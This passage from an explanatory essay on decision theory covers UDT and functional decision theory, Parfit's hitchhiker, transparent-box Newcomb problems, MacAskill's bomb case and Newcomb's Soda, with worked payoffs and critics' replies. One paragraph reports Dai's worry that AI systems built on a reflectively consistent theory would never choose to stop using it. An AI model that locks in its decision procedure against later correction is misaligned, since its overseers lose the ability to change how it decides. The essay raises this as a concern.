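Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the player considers odd and even equally likely, so the expected value of a policy of paying is again $4,950. Then she calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

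The world she would be paying for is now mathematically impossible. Paying was the better policy if her starting beliefs left out the digits of pi, but it was certain to lose $100 if they included all of arithmetic. So whether UDT recommends paying depends on how much mathematics we include in her starting beliefs. Dai's procedure leaves this to what he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he lists mathematical uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

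Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to replace the intuition with proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the policies in turn, searching for a proof that following the policy leads to that outcome, and returns the first policy with such a proof. In retro blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The search finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the algorithm would also refuse. The procedure therefore refuses.

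The method needs unlimited computing power, which Soares and Fallenstein accept in a definition of a good choice. A worse fault is that it can misjudge other programs. For example, suppose a program always outputs "low" and earns 1, where "medium" would earn 2 and "high" would earn 3. One can prove that this program never outputs "medium". Since a false premise implies anything, one can also prove that if it outputs "medium", it earns 3. The search may then report "medium" as the program's best option.

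The fault disappears when the procedure evaluates itself. If the procedure could prove that it would never choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome. It would then choose it, contradicting the first proof. So no such proof exists, provided arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to say what would have happened.

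*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) calls the usual definitions of FDT opaque and redefines the theory as a search over programs, using a model of the environment that a computer could run. The advantage is that we don't have to suppose that one fixed program returns something it never returns, because every candidate in the search really does return its own output. But someone still has to supply the model, including everything in it that depends on which program the agent runs.

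### The price of settling things early

LessWrong illustrates UDT's view of threats with Alice, who says she will beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose the theft would cost her $100 and revenge would cost her another $500. If she is known to let thefts go, Bob steals and she loses $100. If she is known to take revenge, he steals with a smaller probability s, but she then loses $600, because she carries out the threat even after it has failed to deter him. Her average loss is s × $600, so revenge is the better policy if s is below one-sixth.

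A threat like Alice's works only if the other side adjusts to it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate him completely. He writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it. The agent does and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

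The agent would have done better to settle on 5 before simulating anyone, provided the human knew it had done so. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about what the other will do. But if both settle on 9, they get nothing. In this situation, which researchers call a commitment race, the players compete to decide while knowing the least.

An agent can commit to a policy and still respond to what it learns, because the policy can specify what to do given later evidence. But an agent that hasn't thought much yet may choose a bad policy. A reader commenting on Chris_Leong's post objected that real agents have limited time and information and should revise how they decide as they learn. Chris_Leong replied that timeless theories describe an ideal for limited agents to approximate, and that new information can make anyone's earlier calculations out of date.

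Chris_Leong questions how often the ideal would benefit an agent. Because of random noise, even someone who knows an agent's source code probably won't know exactly what the agent is observing. Being easy to predict may also benefit an agent if predictors are more accurate about some kinds of agent than others. An agent could then lose more by being hard to predict than it gains by choosing the best policy.

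### Dai's later doubts

Dai later recalled that UDT looked like a clear advance in its early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once. By 2023 he was no longer sure that it was even on the right track. He thought the work had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized, and he listed seven open problems. One is that there is no account of what would follow if an agent gave an output that it won't in fact give. Another is that UDT assumes an agent who can read her own source code, which no human can do. The others include commitment races, UDT's difficulty with selfish values, and the tournament in which a few CDT agents outscore a majority of TDT or UDT agents.

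A researcher developing a newer mathematical theory of learning agents replied that the theory could handle most of the problems on the list. Dai, who had by then mostly stopped working on decision theory, still thought most of them were wide open.

He doesn't think he has settled his own policy, either. If he later follows something like UDT, he expects it will be because he thinks it right at that point, not because he committed to it earlier, though he says he is unsure about this. He objects even more strongly to building UDT into AI systems, because if the theory is reflectively consistent, they would never decide to stop using it.

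## Parfit's hitchhiker: functional decision theory and its critics

Paying Omega can seem pointless because the reward lies in a world that never existed. In a case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a stranded traveler gets out of the desert alive by being someone who pays.

A woman's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby stops. She offers him $100 to take her home, where she keeps her money. He can't make her pay once they arrive, so he has to judge now whether she will. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip costs him $20 in food and gas, and he cares only about money. He gains $80 if she pays and loses $20 if she doesn't, so he expects to profit only if he thinks she is more than 20% likely to pay.

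Parfit's traveler can't lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice gives her away. She also knows that she never does what would be worse for her, and that paying will be worse for her once she is home. So she can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver notices and leaves her stranded. Yudkowsky thinks this case is the best intuitive reason to take other people's predictions into account when deciding, because a selfish driver doesn't want to reward one way of thinking over another.

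### Home and safe

Yudkowsky and Soares set the harm of being left to die at $1,000,000 and the fee at $1,000. We can keep the $1,000,000 but use the $100 fee that Yudkowsky uses elsewhere. Once the driver has brought the hitchhiker home, paying would cost her $100 and keeping the money would cost her nothing.

A CDT agent keeps the $100, because nothing she does at home can affect whether the driver rescued her. An EDT agent keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $100 poorer. An FDT agent pays. She considers what would be true if her decision procedure returned "pay" in this situation, including that the driver would have expected payment and brought her home.

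The driver predicts in the desert whether each agent will pay him in town. If he is right 99% of the time, he gives one CDT agent in a hundred a free ride and wrongly leaves one FDT agent in a hundred behind.

| Agent | What she does once home | Average loss if the driver is never wrong | Average loss if he is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keeps the $100 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
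| EDT | Keeps the $100 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| FDT | Pays | $100 | $10,099 |

### A driver barely better than a coin

Let q be the chance that the driver reads a passenger correctly, and suppose he rescues everyone he takes for a payer. On average,

someone who would pay loses q × $100 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000,

someone who wouldn't pay loses q × $1,000,000.

The two losses are equal when q is about 50.0025%. Yudkowsky's example of a faint influence is a predictor who does 0.0001 better than chance, which makes q 50.01%. At that accuracy, payers lose about $150 less on average than non-payers.

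But a driver who wants only money wouldn't act on so weak a hint unless almost exactly a fifth of all passengers pay. If noticeably more pay, he profits by rescuing everyone, and if noticeably fewer do, he rescues nobody. If he reads passengers with 90% accuracy, his reading affects what he does whenever between about 3% and 69% of them pay. Yudkowsky's point still holds as a point about calculation. If a driver's treatment of a CDT agent depends even slightly on her disposition, her calculations are slightly off, which changes her choice when she is choosing an amount of money rather than yes or no.

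Yudkowsky likes to imagine that the driver is Paul Ekman, who spent decades studying tiny facial movements. He also admits that the real-life case isn't purely decision-determined, because some honest people blush easily and other people sincerely expect to pay but then don't.

A CDT agent will pay if she thinks the next driver will look up her record, because paying now would cause a later rescue. But if everyone knows that she will need exactly five rides, she won't pay for the fifth, since no later rescue depends on it. The fifth driver can work this out and will refuse to take her, whatever her record. She therefore has no reason to pay for the fourth ride either, and so on back to the first. Yudkowsky makes this argument about five rounds of Newcomb's problem.

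### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same expected utility sum for CDT, EDT and FDT, with one more term, x, for everything the agent has observed. An FDT agent reads the sum's "if a" as "if my decision function returned a on input x". Writing f for that function and "do" for surgery, she picks the act with the highest

E[U given do(f(x) = a)].

The hitchhiker's observations appear only as an input to f. She doesn't hold "I am home" fixed when she considers different outputs, so she can treat the rescue as depending on the output. Her goals are also an input, so the function can stay fixed while they change.

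Yudkowsky and Soares introduce subjunctive dependence to settle what else varies with the output. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display would have written something different if the display had been different. Correlation alone doesn't count. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one had been green.

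FDT takes from TDT the idea of varying a computation's output wherever something runs or models it. Like UDT, it still considers worlds that the agent's observations have ruled out. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causation instead of the physical one.

| Theory | What the agent holds fixed | How she uses observations | What she chooses |
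|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Whatever doesn't depend on her computation's output | Updates her beliefs before comparing outputs | An act |
| UDT (version 1.1) | Her starting probabilities and utility function | Looks up the act her policy gives for them | A policy |
| FDT | Whatever doesn't subjunctively depend on her function's output | Feeds them to the function, without ruling out worlds | An act in the 2017 paper, a policy in the version its authors prefer |

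### Two transparent boxes

In Gibbard and Harper's variation on Newcomb's problem, the player sees the million before deciding whether to take the thousand. This has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, with the million corresponding to the rescue and the thousand to the driver's fee. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version from Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The Predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full.

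If she sees that both boxes are full, taking both gets her $1,001,000 and taking only box B gets her $1,000,000, so a CDT agent takes both. An EDT agent does too, because she can already see what is in box B and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. If box B were opaque, she would take only that box.

A UDT agent compares policies by the beliefs she held before she looked. Any sensible player takes the thousand if box B is empty, so the policies differ only in what she does when it is full:

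Leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the visible thousand, and so does an FDT agent. MacDermott and colleagues say the FDT agent does this because she doesn't condition on what she sees. A CDT agent who also ignored her observations would leave the thousand too, without any logical notion of causation.

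It is less clear what TDT recommends. Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that any reflectively consistent theory must pass up the thousand, and he wanted TDT to match Gloria on problems like this one. Whether a TDT agent leaves the thousand depends on how she treats the full box in front of her. If she holds its contents fixed while varying her output, she takes both boxes. If she follows the arrows in her diagram, her output determines the forecast, which determines what is in the box. Box B would then have been empty if she took both, so she leaves the thousand. Following the arrows is closer to TDT's usual procedure, and it also leads her to pay Parfit's driver. She can pay him and still refuse Omega, because no arrow runs from her output to the coin toss.

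Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how the two stories are told, since one draws attention to a corpse in the desert and the other to money left on a table. Paying the driver also feels like a moral duty to someone who saved your life.

They also argue that an EDT agent facing these boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she does better if she can't see what is in box B. In *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending FDT, she would pay up to $998,999 to stop someone from telling her the prediction. An FDT agent has no use for the blindfold, because she makes the same choice with or without it.

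### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which the FDT agent burns to death. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly kill her if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

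CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

The FDT agent compares the expected losses of the two policies. If D is the loss from dying this way, people who would take Left lose D once in 10²⁴ cases, while people who would take Right always lose $100. Left is the better policy as long as D is below $10²⁶.

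Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection using a case with lower stakes. An agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is excellent but fallible at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, since people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz thinks that rarity is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

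The researcher Abram Demski, replying under MacAskill's critique, compares the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should also say how agents come to face it, and then judge them by how they do on average under that arrangement. MacAskill thinks this gives too much weight to old beliefs. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, you should obviously eat the hummus. Demski agrees, because the best policy by your old beliefs was to eat whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer.

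That answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with the gambler is weaker. His money is gone once the dice have fallen, whereas she can still pay $100 and walk away. An FDT agent has to say that the predictor doesn't leave Left empty for someone who would walk away at this point.

Another commenter asks what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, a UDT agent can take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, and the rare person who finds a bomb pays and survives, so UDT gives the answer MacAskill wants. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real one can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that taking Left doesn't matter if she is the simulation and kills her if she isn't, and so take Right. A UDT agent can't be selfish in this way, because her utility function ranks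 whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter regards this as a real difficulty in applying UDT to humans, who plausibly care about themselves in that way.

In another of Schwarz's cases, the FDT agent does worse than a CDT agent even without bad luck. A man knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "don't have a child", he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So he has the child, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. A commenter replied that if each generation's choice perfectly matched the last, the family could never have started, since its first member would have had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that he meant a reliable match rather than a perfect one. He could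 see no statistical sense in which the FDT agents do better. They do better only if we count the people who would otherwise never have existed.

### Which machines run the same function?

Before an FDT agent can apply her formula, she has to know what in the world depends on her decision function. Parfit's driver predicts whether the traveler will pay by looking for a blush. A blush doesn't compute anything, but the traveler blushes because she foresees that she won't pay, and that forecast depends on what her function will return. The connection is less clear in most other cases.

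MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor doesn't run or model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent should treat the correlation as a coincidence and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks nearly all realistic predictors are like this. If so, FDT agents would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski is willing to accept that result when the predictor's method is this weak. He also suggests that the dependence could be partial, for example if a tenth of Scots had read the same fairy tale as children and it shaped how they choose.

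MacAskill next imagines a physical process, such as the smoking lesion, that changes by tiny steps into a full predictor. At some step, an FDT agent must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. Demski replies that an agent who maximizes expected utility always switches somewhere, including a CDT agent who is unsure which of two causal diagrams is right. His reply answers the complaint about sudden switches well, but it doesn't settle where an FDT agent should switch.

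More fundamentally, MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a machine computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign machine computes the negative of each sum if the sign means the same thing there as here, but it computes the same thing as ours if people there use the sign the other way around, and the hardware is consistent with both. He adds that on many accounts of computation, one physical process runs many computations at once. Some part of the US economy might therefore match the agent's function, and functional decision theory would then require her to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

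Demski calls this a big challenge for FDT. But he thinks we would need facts about which computation is running even without FDT, for instance to say which organisms are suffering. He also suggests treating judgments about what depends on a function as subjective, the way many people already treat probabilities.

Schwarz raises a related problem about what to hold fixed when an agent imagines her function returning a different answer to today's problem. If she can't keep its answers to other problems the same, she might choose an act today because a different act has advantages in some other situation.

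In August 2025, a defense of FDT blamed such critiques on confusion about problems like Newcomb's. In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* presented MacAskill's worry as a pair of cases. In each, box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $3,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. One predictor tests for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other runs a simulation that is right and wrong about exactly the same people. An FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor tests for the gene, but only box B when the predictor runs the simulation. Now suppose both predictors send their results to the boxes, and whichever result arrives first decides the contents. The paper argues that the order of arrival can't matter, because the results always agree.

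A defender can reply that if the agent's function returned something else, the two results would differ, because her gene would stay the same. But this assumes there is a fact about what would happen if a mathematical function had a different value, and the essay denies that there is.

### A good disposition and a rational act

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. They ask whether you would be glad to hear that your daughter follows FDT, and whether it would be odd to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her in case they made her worse off.

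MacAskill thinks this confuses a standard for judging acts with the best procedure for a person to follow. The two can differ. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but a beginner plays better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards for acts, whereas the question about the daughter concerns procedures. The best procedure depends on the world she lives in, so if people burned FDT agents at the stake, for example, you would hope she followed something else.

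He prefers to apply CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and dispositions. On this view, the best disposition for Parfit's traveler is to pay, and her best act once she is home is to keep the money. These judgments don't contradict each other because they are about different things. Schwarz, in *Binding and Pre-emptive Binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a commitment as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. So the case for binding yourself before the prediction doesn't show what you should choose if you are still free when you see the boxes.

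Demski replies that separating the levels only makes the argument for FDT clearer, because the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should recommend the best acts. He adds that CDT isn't reflectively consistent, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT again.

The traveler also has no button she can press in the desert to bind herself to paying. The driver is trying to predict what she will do once she is free to keep the money, so she can have the good disposition only if she really will pay. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes a similar case, in which someone can get herself to leave the thousand tomorrow only by concluding that leaving it is rational. If the traveler accepts MacAskill's account and always acts on it, she would keep the money once she was home, so the driver won't take her. MacAskill can consistently say that she would be better off if she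 were sometimes irrational. But she can't always follow his account of rational acts and also have the disposition he recommends.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, published in July 2026, takes a middle position. It treats paying as cooperation with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. Once home, the woman pays because of what she owes her earlier self in the desert. This view is easier to accept than the claim that a choice can determine an earlier rescue, but it means giving up FDT's claim to be the correct theory of rational choice.

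### What the rival theories give up

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* answers the bomb case by showing that CDT and EDT agents also violate principles that seem indisputable. It builds on a game from the philosopher Jack Spencer. Box 3 always holds $40. If the predictor expects the player to take box 3, it puts $50 in each of boxes 1 and 2. If it expects her to take box 1 or box 2, it leaves that box empty and puts $100 in the other.

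However a CDT agent divides her confidence, the expected contents of boxes 1 and 2 add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. She therefore always takes box 1 or box 2 over the sure $40, and the predictor has almost certainly left the box she takes empty.

Suppose she can take $5 in one room or play this game in another, and the predictor makes its prediction only after she has entered. A CDT agent foresees that she would win nothing in the game, so she takes the $5, even though she could have walked into the other room and picked up $40. In the essay's higher-stakes version, a CDT agent burns to death when she could have had a cookie. According to the essay, this happens to her every time, whereas an FDT agent faces MacAskill's bomb once in a trillion trillion cases.

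The CDT agent could decide beforehand to take the $40 and stick to that plan. But anyone who accepts this has no obvious reason to object when an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box. EDT agents avoid this trap, but they pay to avoid information.

So the plausibility of Guaranteed Payoffs isn't enough to refute FDT, because CDT and EDT agents also violate plausible principles. A critic can still hold that Guaranteed Payoffs is the most secure of these principles. The CDT agent loses $35 because she can't trust herself with a later choice, while the agent facing the bomb has no later choices and knows exactly what will happen to her if she takes Left.

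The essay also describes a more moderate view, which it attributes to Gauthier, that it is rational to abandon a commitment if carrying it out would leave you worse off than never having made it. Someone who follows this rule leaves the visible thousand, because she still has a million she wouldn't otherwise have got. By the same reasoning she pays Parfit's driver, but she also pays $100 to avoid the bomb.

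### Changing what the traveler wants

Schwarz thinks it would be simpler to get travelers home by keeping CDT and changing the agent's utility function, which is how he would design an agent to do well in a world like ours. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma, and a victim too proud to give in to a blackmailer refuses to pay. Likewise, if breaking her word to the driver bothers the traveler more than losing $100, she pays him while following CDT, so he can safely take her home. Schwarz admits that such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks we almost never face that choice in real life.

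A driver who only wants his $100 has no reason to care whether the hitchhiker pays because of her decision procedure or because of her values, and anyone who later hears that she paid can't tell which it was. To find out, we would need a case like the transparent boxes, where she has made no promise and nobody is waiting for the money.

Schwarz's traveler comes close to the idea that a person's values settle her choices in advance, since how much she values keeping her word compared with money already determines, while she is in the desert, whether she will pay once she is home. But, like Gloria's wish for the million, that preference has to last until the moment of choice.

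## Newcomb's Soda: a drink that alters what you want

Parfit's traveler wants the same things at home as she did in the desert. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter changes what a person wants after she has had time to plan but before she acts.

A subject in a double-blind trial drinks one of two sodas, and neither she nor the staff know which. A pseudo-random algorithm gives half the subjects a Chocolate Soda, which produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half a Vanilla Soda, which does the same for vanilla. The desire is subconscious, so she learns of it only by seeing which ice cream she picks. She then enters a room with one ice cream of each flavor and eats one. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk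 the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

The soda has the same role as the lesion that makes people smoke or the gene that makes them chew gum. Yudkowsky prefers the gum example because smoking actually causes cancer, and readers find that hard to set aside. Unlike the lesion and the gene, the soda comes late enough that the subject can decide before she receives it.

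### Before the drink and after it

An EDT agent looking at the two ice creams treats her choice as news about what she drank:

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate. But suppose someone had offered, before the drink, to hold her to one flavor. A commitment made then says nothing about which soda the algorithm will pick:

Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

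Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

She would commit to vanilla, and would pay almost $1,000 for a way to do it. Without one, she eats chocolate an hour later, although she cares about money as much as before.

A CDT agent gives some probability p to having drunk the Chocolate Soda, and nothing she eats can change p. The same holds in TDT. The algorithm assigned the sodas without regard to anyone's decision, so a TDT agent's diagram has no arrow from the output of her computation to the soda.

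| Theory | Chocolate, before the drink | Vanilla, before the drink | Chocolate, after it | Vanilla, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT and TDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

An EDT agent can deny that she is inconsistent, since the early decision and the late one give her different evidence. Yudkowsky answers that a CDT agent can make a similar excuse in Newcomb's problem, where an early decision causes the Predictor to fill box B and a late one doesn't. He accepts neither excuse, because in both problems a person who makes a given choice gets the same money no matter when she decides on it.

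He tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's Problem. Three would take only box B, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. He admits that four people prove little, but their answers count against Nozick's suggestion that people follow a weighted mixture of EDT and CDT. EDT favors taking one box and eating chocolate, by $799,000 in each case, while CDT favors taking two boxes and eating vanilla, by $1,000 in each case. A mixture that leads someone to take one box should therefore lead her to eat chocolate.

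### The case for chocolate

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the EDT agent's choice by comparing winnings. If the soda matched the flavor chosen 99.9999% of the time instead of 90%, a million chocolate eaters would collect about $1 trillion in total, and a million vanilla eaters about $1 billion. The essay argues that anyone who takes one box because one-boxers end up rich should find this persuasive too.

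A commenter on the essay points out that these totals are averages over the wrong people. Someone who reasons her way to chocolate should look at others who reasoned as she did. They all eat chocolate, but the algorithm gave half of them the Vanilla Soda, so they average $500,000, while people who reason their way to vanilla average $501,000. The soda pushed most of the people in the $900,000 average toward chocolate. In Newcomb's problem, people who reason their way to one box do average $900,000, because the Predictor responds to the choice they will make.

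The essay also disputes the claim that EDT changes its advice. It argues that if all the earlier subjects had bound themselves before drinking, and 90% of them still matched their sodas, then an EDT agent should commit to chocolate in advance and would not need to change its choice later. This inference is correct, but a soda can't influence a commitment made before anyone drinks it. With random assignment, such a match could only be a fluke. If it persisted, the obvious explanation would be that the algorithm was predicting people's commitments, which would turn the trial into Newcomb's problem.

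### Noticing what you want

Many defenders of EDT would rather not eat the chocolate. In *An odd decision theory* (2025), Pruss describes a gene that causes a horrible death and makes people likely to choose one flavor of ice cream. He calls it silly to avoid that flavor because of the gene. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a careful EDT agent wouldn't avoid it.

His argument is known as the tickle defense. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a gene that gives people a taste for grapes and also makes them burst into flames. If you don't know someone's tastes, seeing them eat grapes is evidence that they have the gene. But if you already notice that you want grapes, eating them gives you no further evidence. The craving is the "tickle", and once an agent takes it into account, EDT and CDT lead to the same choice.

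Yudkowsky made the desire that each soda produces subconscious so that the subject can't detect it by introspection. Her first evidence of which soda she drank is the ice cream she reaches for.

Eells also replied that even an agent who can't feel the craving can notice which way she is leaning and treat that as evidence. If she leans toward chocolate, she has probably drunk the Chocolate Soda, so she may as well switch to vanilla for the extra $1,000. But now she is leaning toward vanilla, which is bad news, so she has to reconsider. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees this process will end. It also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Eells concluded, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to take one box and eat vanilla.

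The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed how such an agent can get stuck. Suppose she grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, and her act becomes weaker evidence as she nears certainty about it. With the soda's payoffs, chocolate looks better as long as choosing it raises the chance of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. An undecided agent drifts toward chocolate until that increase shrinks to exactly a tenth of a point. The flavors then look equally good, and she stops, almost sure she will choose chocolate.

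In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) gives a model in which she resumes deliberating. He works with Newcomb's problem, but the arithmetic is the same. He sees no reason for her to stop deliberating just because two options tie, as long as she can still learn more about her own beliefs and desires. In his model, the evidence her act provides keeps weakening whether or not she has made up her mind. She may lean toward taking one box at first, but once the gap falls below a tenth of a point she starts leaning toward taking both, and she ends up certain that she will.

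This works for an agent who acts with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. It can fail if she thinks hidden factors also influence her. He says she needs access to her own attitudes, though not conscious access, but someone who drinks the soda has no access to the new desire at all. She is more like the agent the philosopher David Lewis had in mind, who can't quite tell how strong her desires are. Lewis granted that the tickle defense works for fully rational people, but he wanted a decision theory that could also advise people like her.

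*Smoking Lesion Steelman* considers agents of this kind. It calls the usual smoking case ill-posed, because EDT agents who know about the lesion don't smoke, so the lesion can't be making them smoke. In its replacement, half of a population of robots gain 10 utility from smoking and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys them all, whether they smoke or not, and each loses 100 utility. Every robot chooses using its utility function but has no beliefs about what that function is.

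If only smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would prove that a robot was on the list, so an EDT smoke-lover would abstain. If robots smoked only through rare random errors, smoking would not be evidence of this, and she would start. The population settles between these cases, with smoke-lovers smoking one and a half times as often as the other robots do by mistake, which is still almost never. EDT smoke-lovers therefore give up a pleasure worth 10 without keeping the hunter away, while a CDT smoke-lover smokes.

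Hidden desires can cause trouble for CDT as well. A commenter imagines a magic sword that is worth 10 to a good person and −90 to an evil one, whom it torments, in a kingdom where nobody knows which they are. Evil people have nothing to gain from the sword and never pick it up. A good EDT agent reasons that only a good person would take it, so she takes it. A good CDT agent who thinks half the population is evil values the sword at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and leaves it. The commenter thinks CDT is right, because the agent has no other evidence that she is good. A human might have some, though, such as a warm feeling at the thought of holding the sword, which would be a tickle.

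### An input or the procedure?

*Did EDT get it right all along?* asks whether a hidden cause like the lesion changes a person's decision theory, utility function or information. Yudkowsky describes the soda's drinkers as having changed tastes, which suggests that the soda changes the utility function. In the formula choice = f(beliefs, utility function, options), the soda then changes an input to f but not f itself. In Dai's notation, the utility function is part of the program, so the soda changes the program.

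In either notation, people who drank different sodas run different computations in Yudkowsky's strict sense, which requires every input to match. He treats the gum gene similarly, with carriers running one computation and everyone else running another. The gene determines which computation a person runs but doesn't affect what either returns. So a carrier who supposes that her computation returns "avoid gum" has to suppose that all the other carriers avoid gum too. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, so she would lose the gum's protection and gain nothing.

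A TDT agent can reason about the soda in the same way. She doesn't know which computation she is running, but eating vanilla earns $1,000 more in either case. If she considers only money, though, the soda doesn't affect her calculation. Agents like her then run effectively the same computation whichever soda they drink, and they all eat vanilla. The 90% match must come from other subjects, who followed their cravings.

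The result can change if the new desire enters the calculation. Suppose eating the flavor she craves is worth w dollars to her.

| | Eats chocolate | Eats vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Drank the Chocolate Soda | $1,000,000 + w | $1,001,000 |
| Drank the Vanilla Soda | $0 | $1,000 + w |

If w is $500, everyone still eats vanilla. If w is $2,000, then under both TDT and CDT, drinkers of the Chocolate Soda should eat chocolate and drinkers of the Vanilla Soda should eat vanilla. Everyone's flavor then matches her soda, although nobody has made a mistake or treated her choice as evidence of which soda she drank. Yudkowsky's verdict that a TDT agent eats vanilla therefore assumes that the craving is worth less than $1,000 to her, or that she is right to ignore it.

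The soda might instead change the drinker's decision procedure. In a reply to comments, the essay's author suggests that the Chocolate Soda could make evidential reasoning seem convincing, while the Vanilla Soda does the same for causal reasoning. People's ice cream choices would then match their sodas even if they thought hard about the problem. A TDT agent would still have no reason to eat chocolate, because supposing a different output doesn't change which soda she drank. But she may no longer be a TDT agent when she chooses, and if the Chocolate Soda has turned her into an EDT agent, she will eat chocolate. TDT could have helped her only before she drank, by giving her a reason to bind herself to vanilla.

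Or the soda might bypass her reasoning and move her hand. Suppose it does this to a fraction r of subjects, and the rest split evenly between the flavors. A 90% match then requires r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.9, so r is 80%. A TDT agent's decision affects what she eats only in the other 20% of cases, so deciding on vanilla is worth $200 on average instead of $1,000. She should still decide on it. But if the soda does take over, neither her old values nor her new ones explain what she eats, because her decision procedure didn't produce it.

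How much a new desire separates two people's computations also depends on what they are deciding. If two subjects who drank different sodas then played a prisoner's dilemma for money, their taste in ice cream would matter as little as the color of Andy's walls, and a TDT agent might still treat the other player's choice as tied to her own. She couldn't do that when choosing ice cream with w at $2,000.

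The soda can change a person's choice without changing f. If w is $2,000, her values beforehand don't determine which flavor she will eat, because that depends on which soda she is randomly given. Before the drink she wants only money, so the best policy she could adopt then is to eat vanilla whichever soda she gets. If she got the Chocolate Soda and kept to that policy, she would satisfy her old values but be $1,000 worse off by her new ones.

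## The Russian nobleman: an agent who expects to want something else

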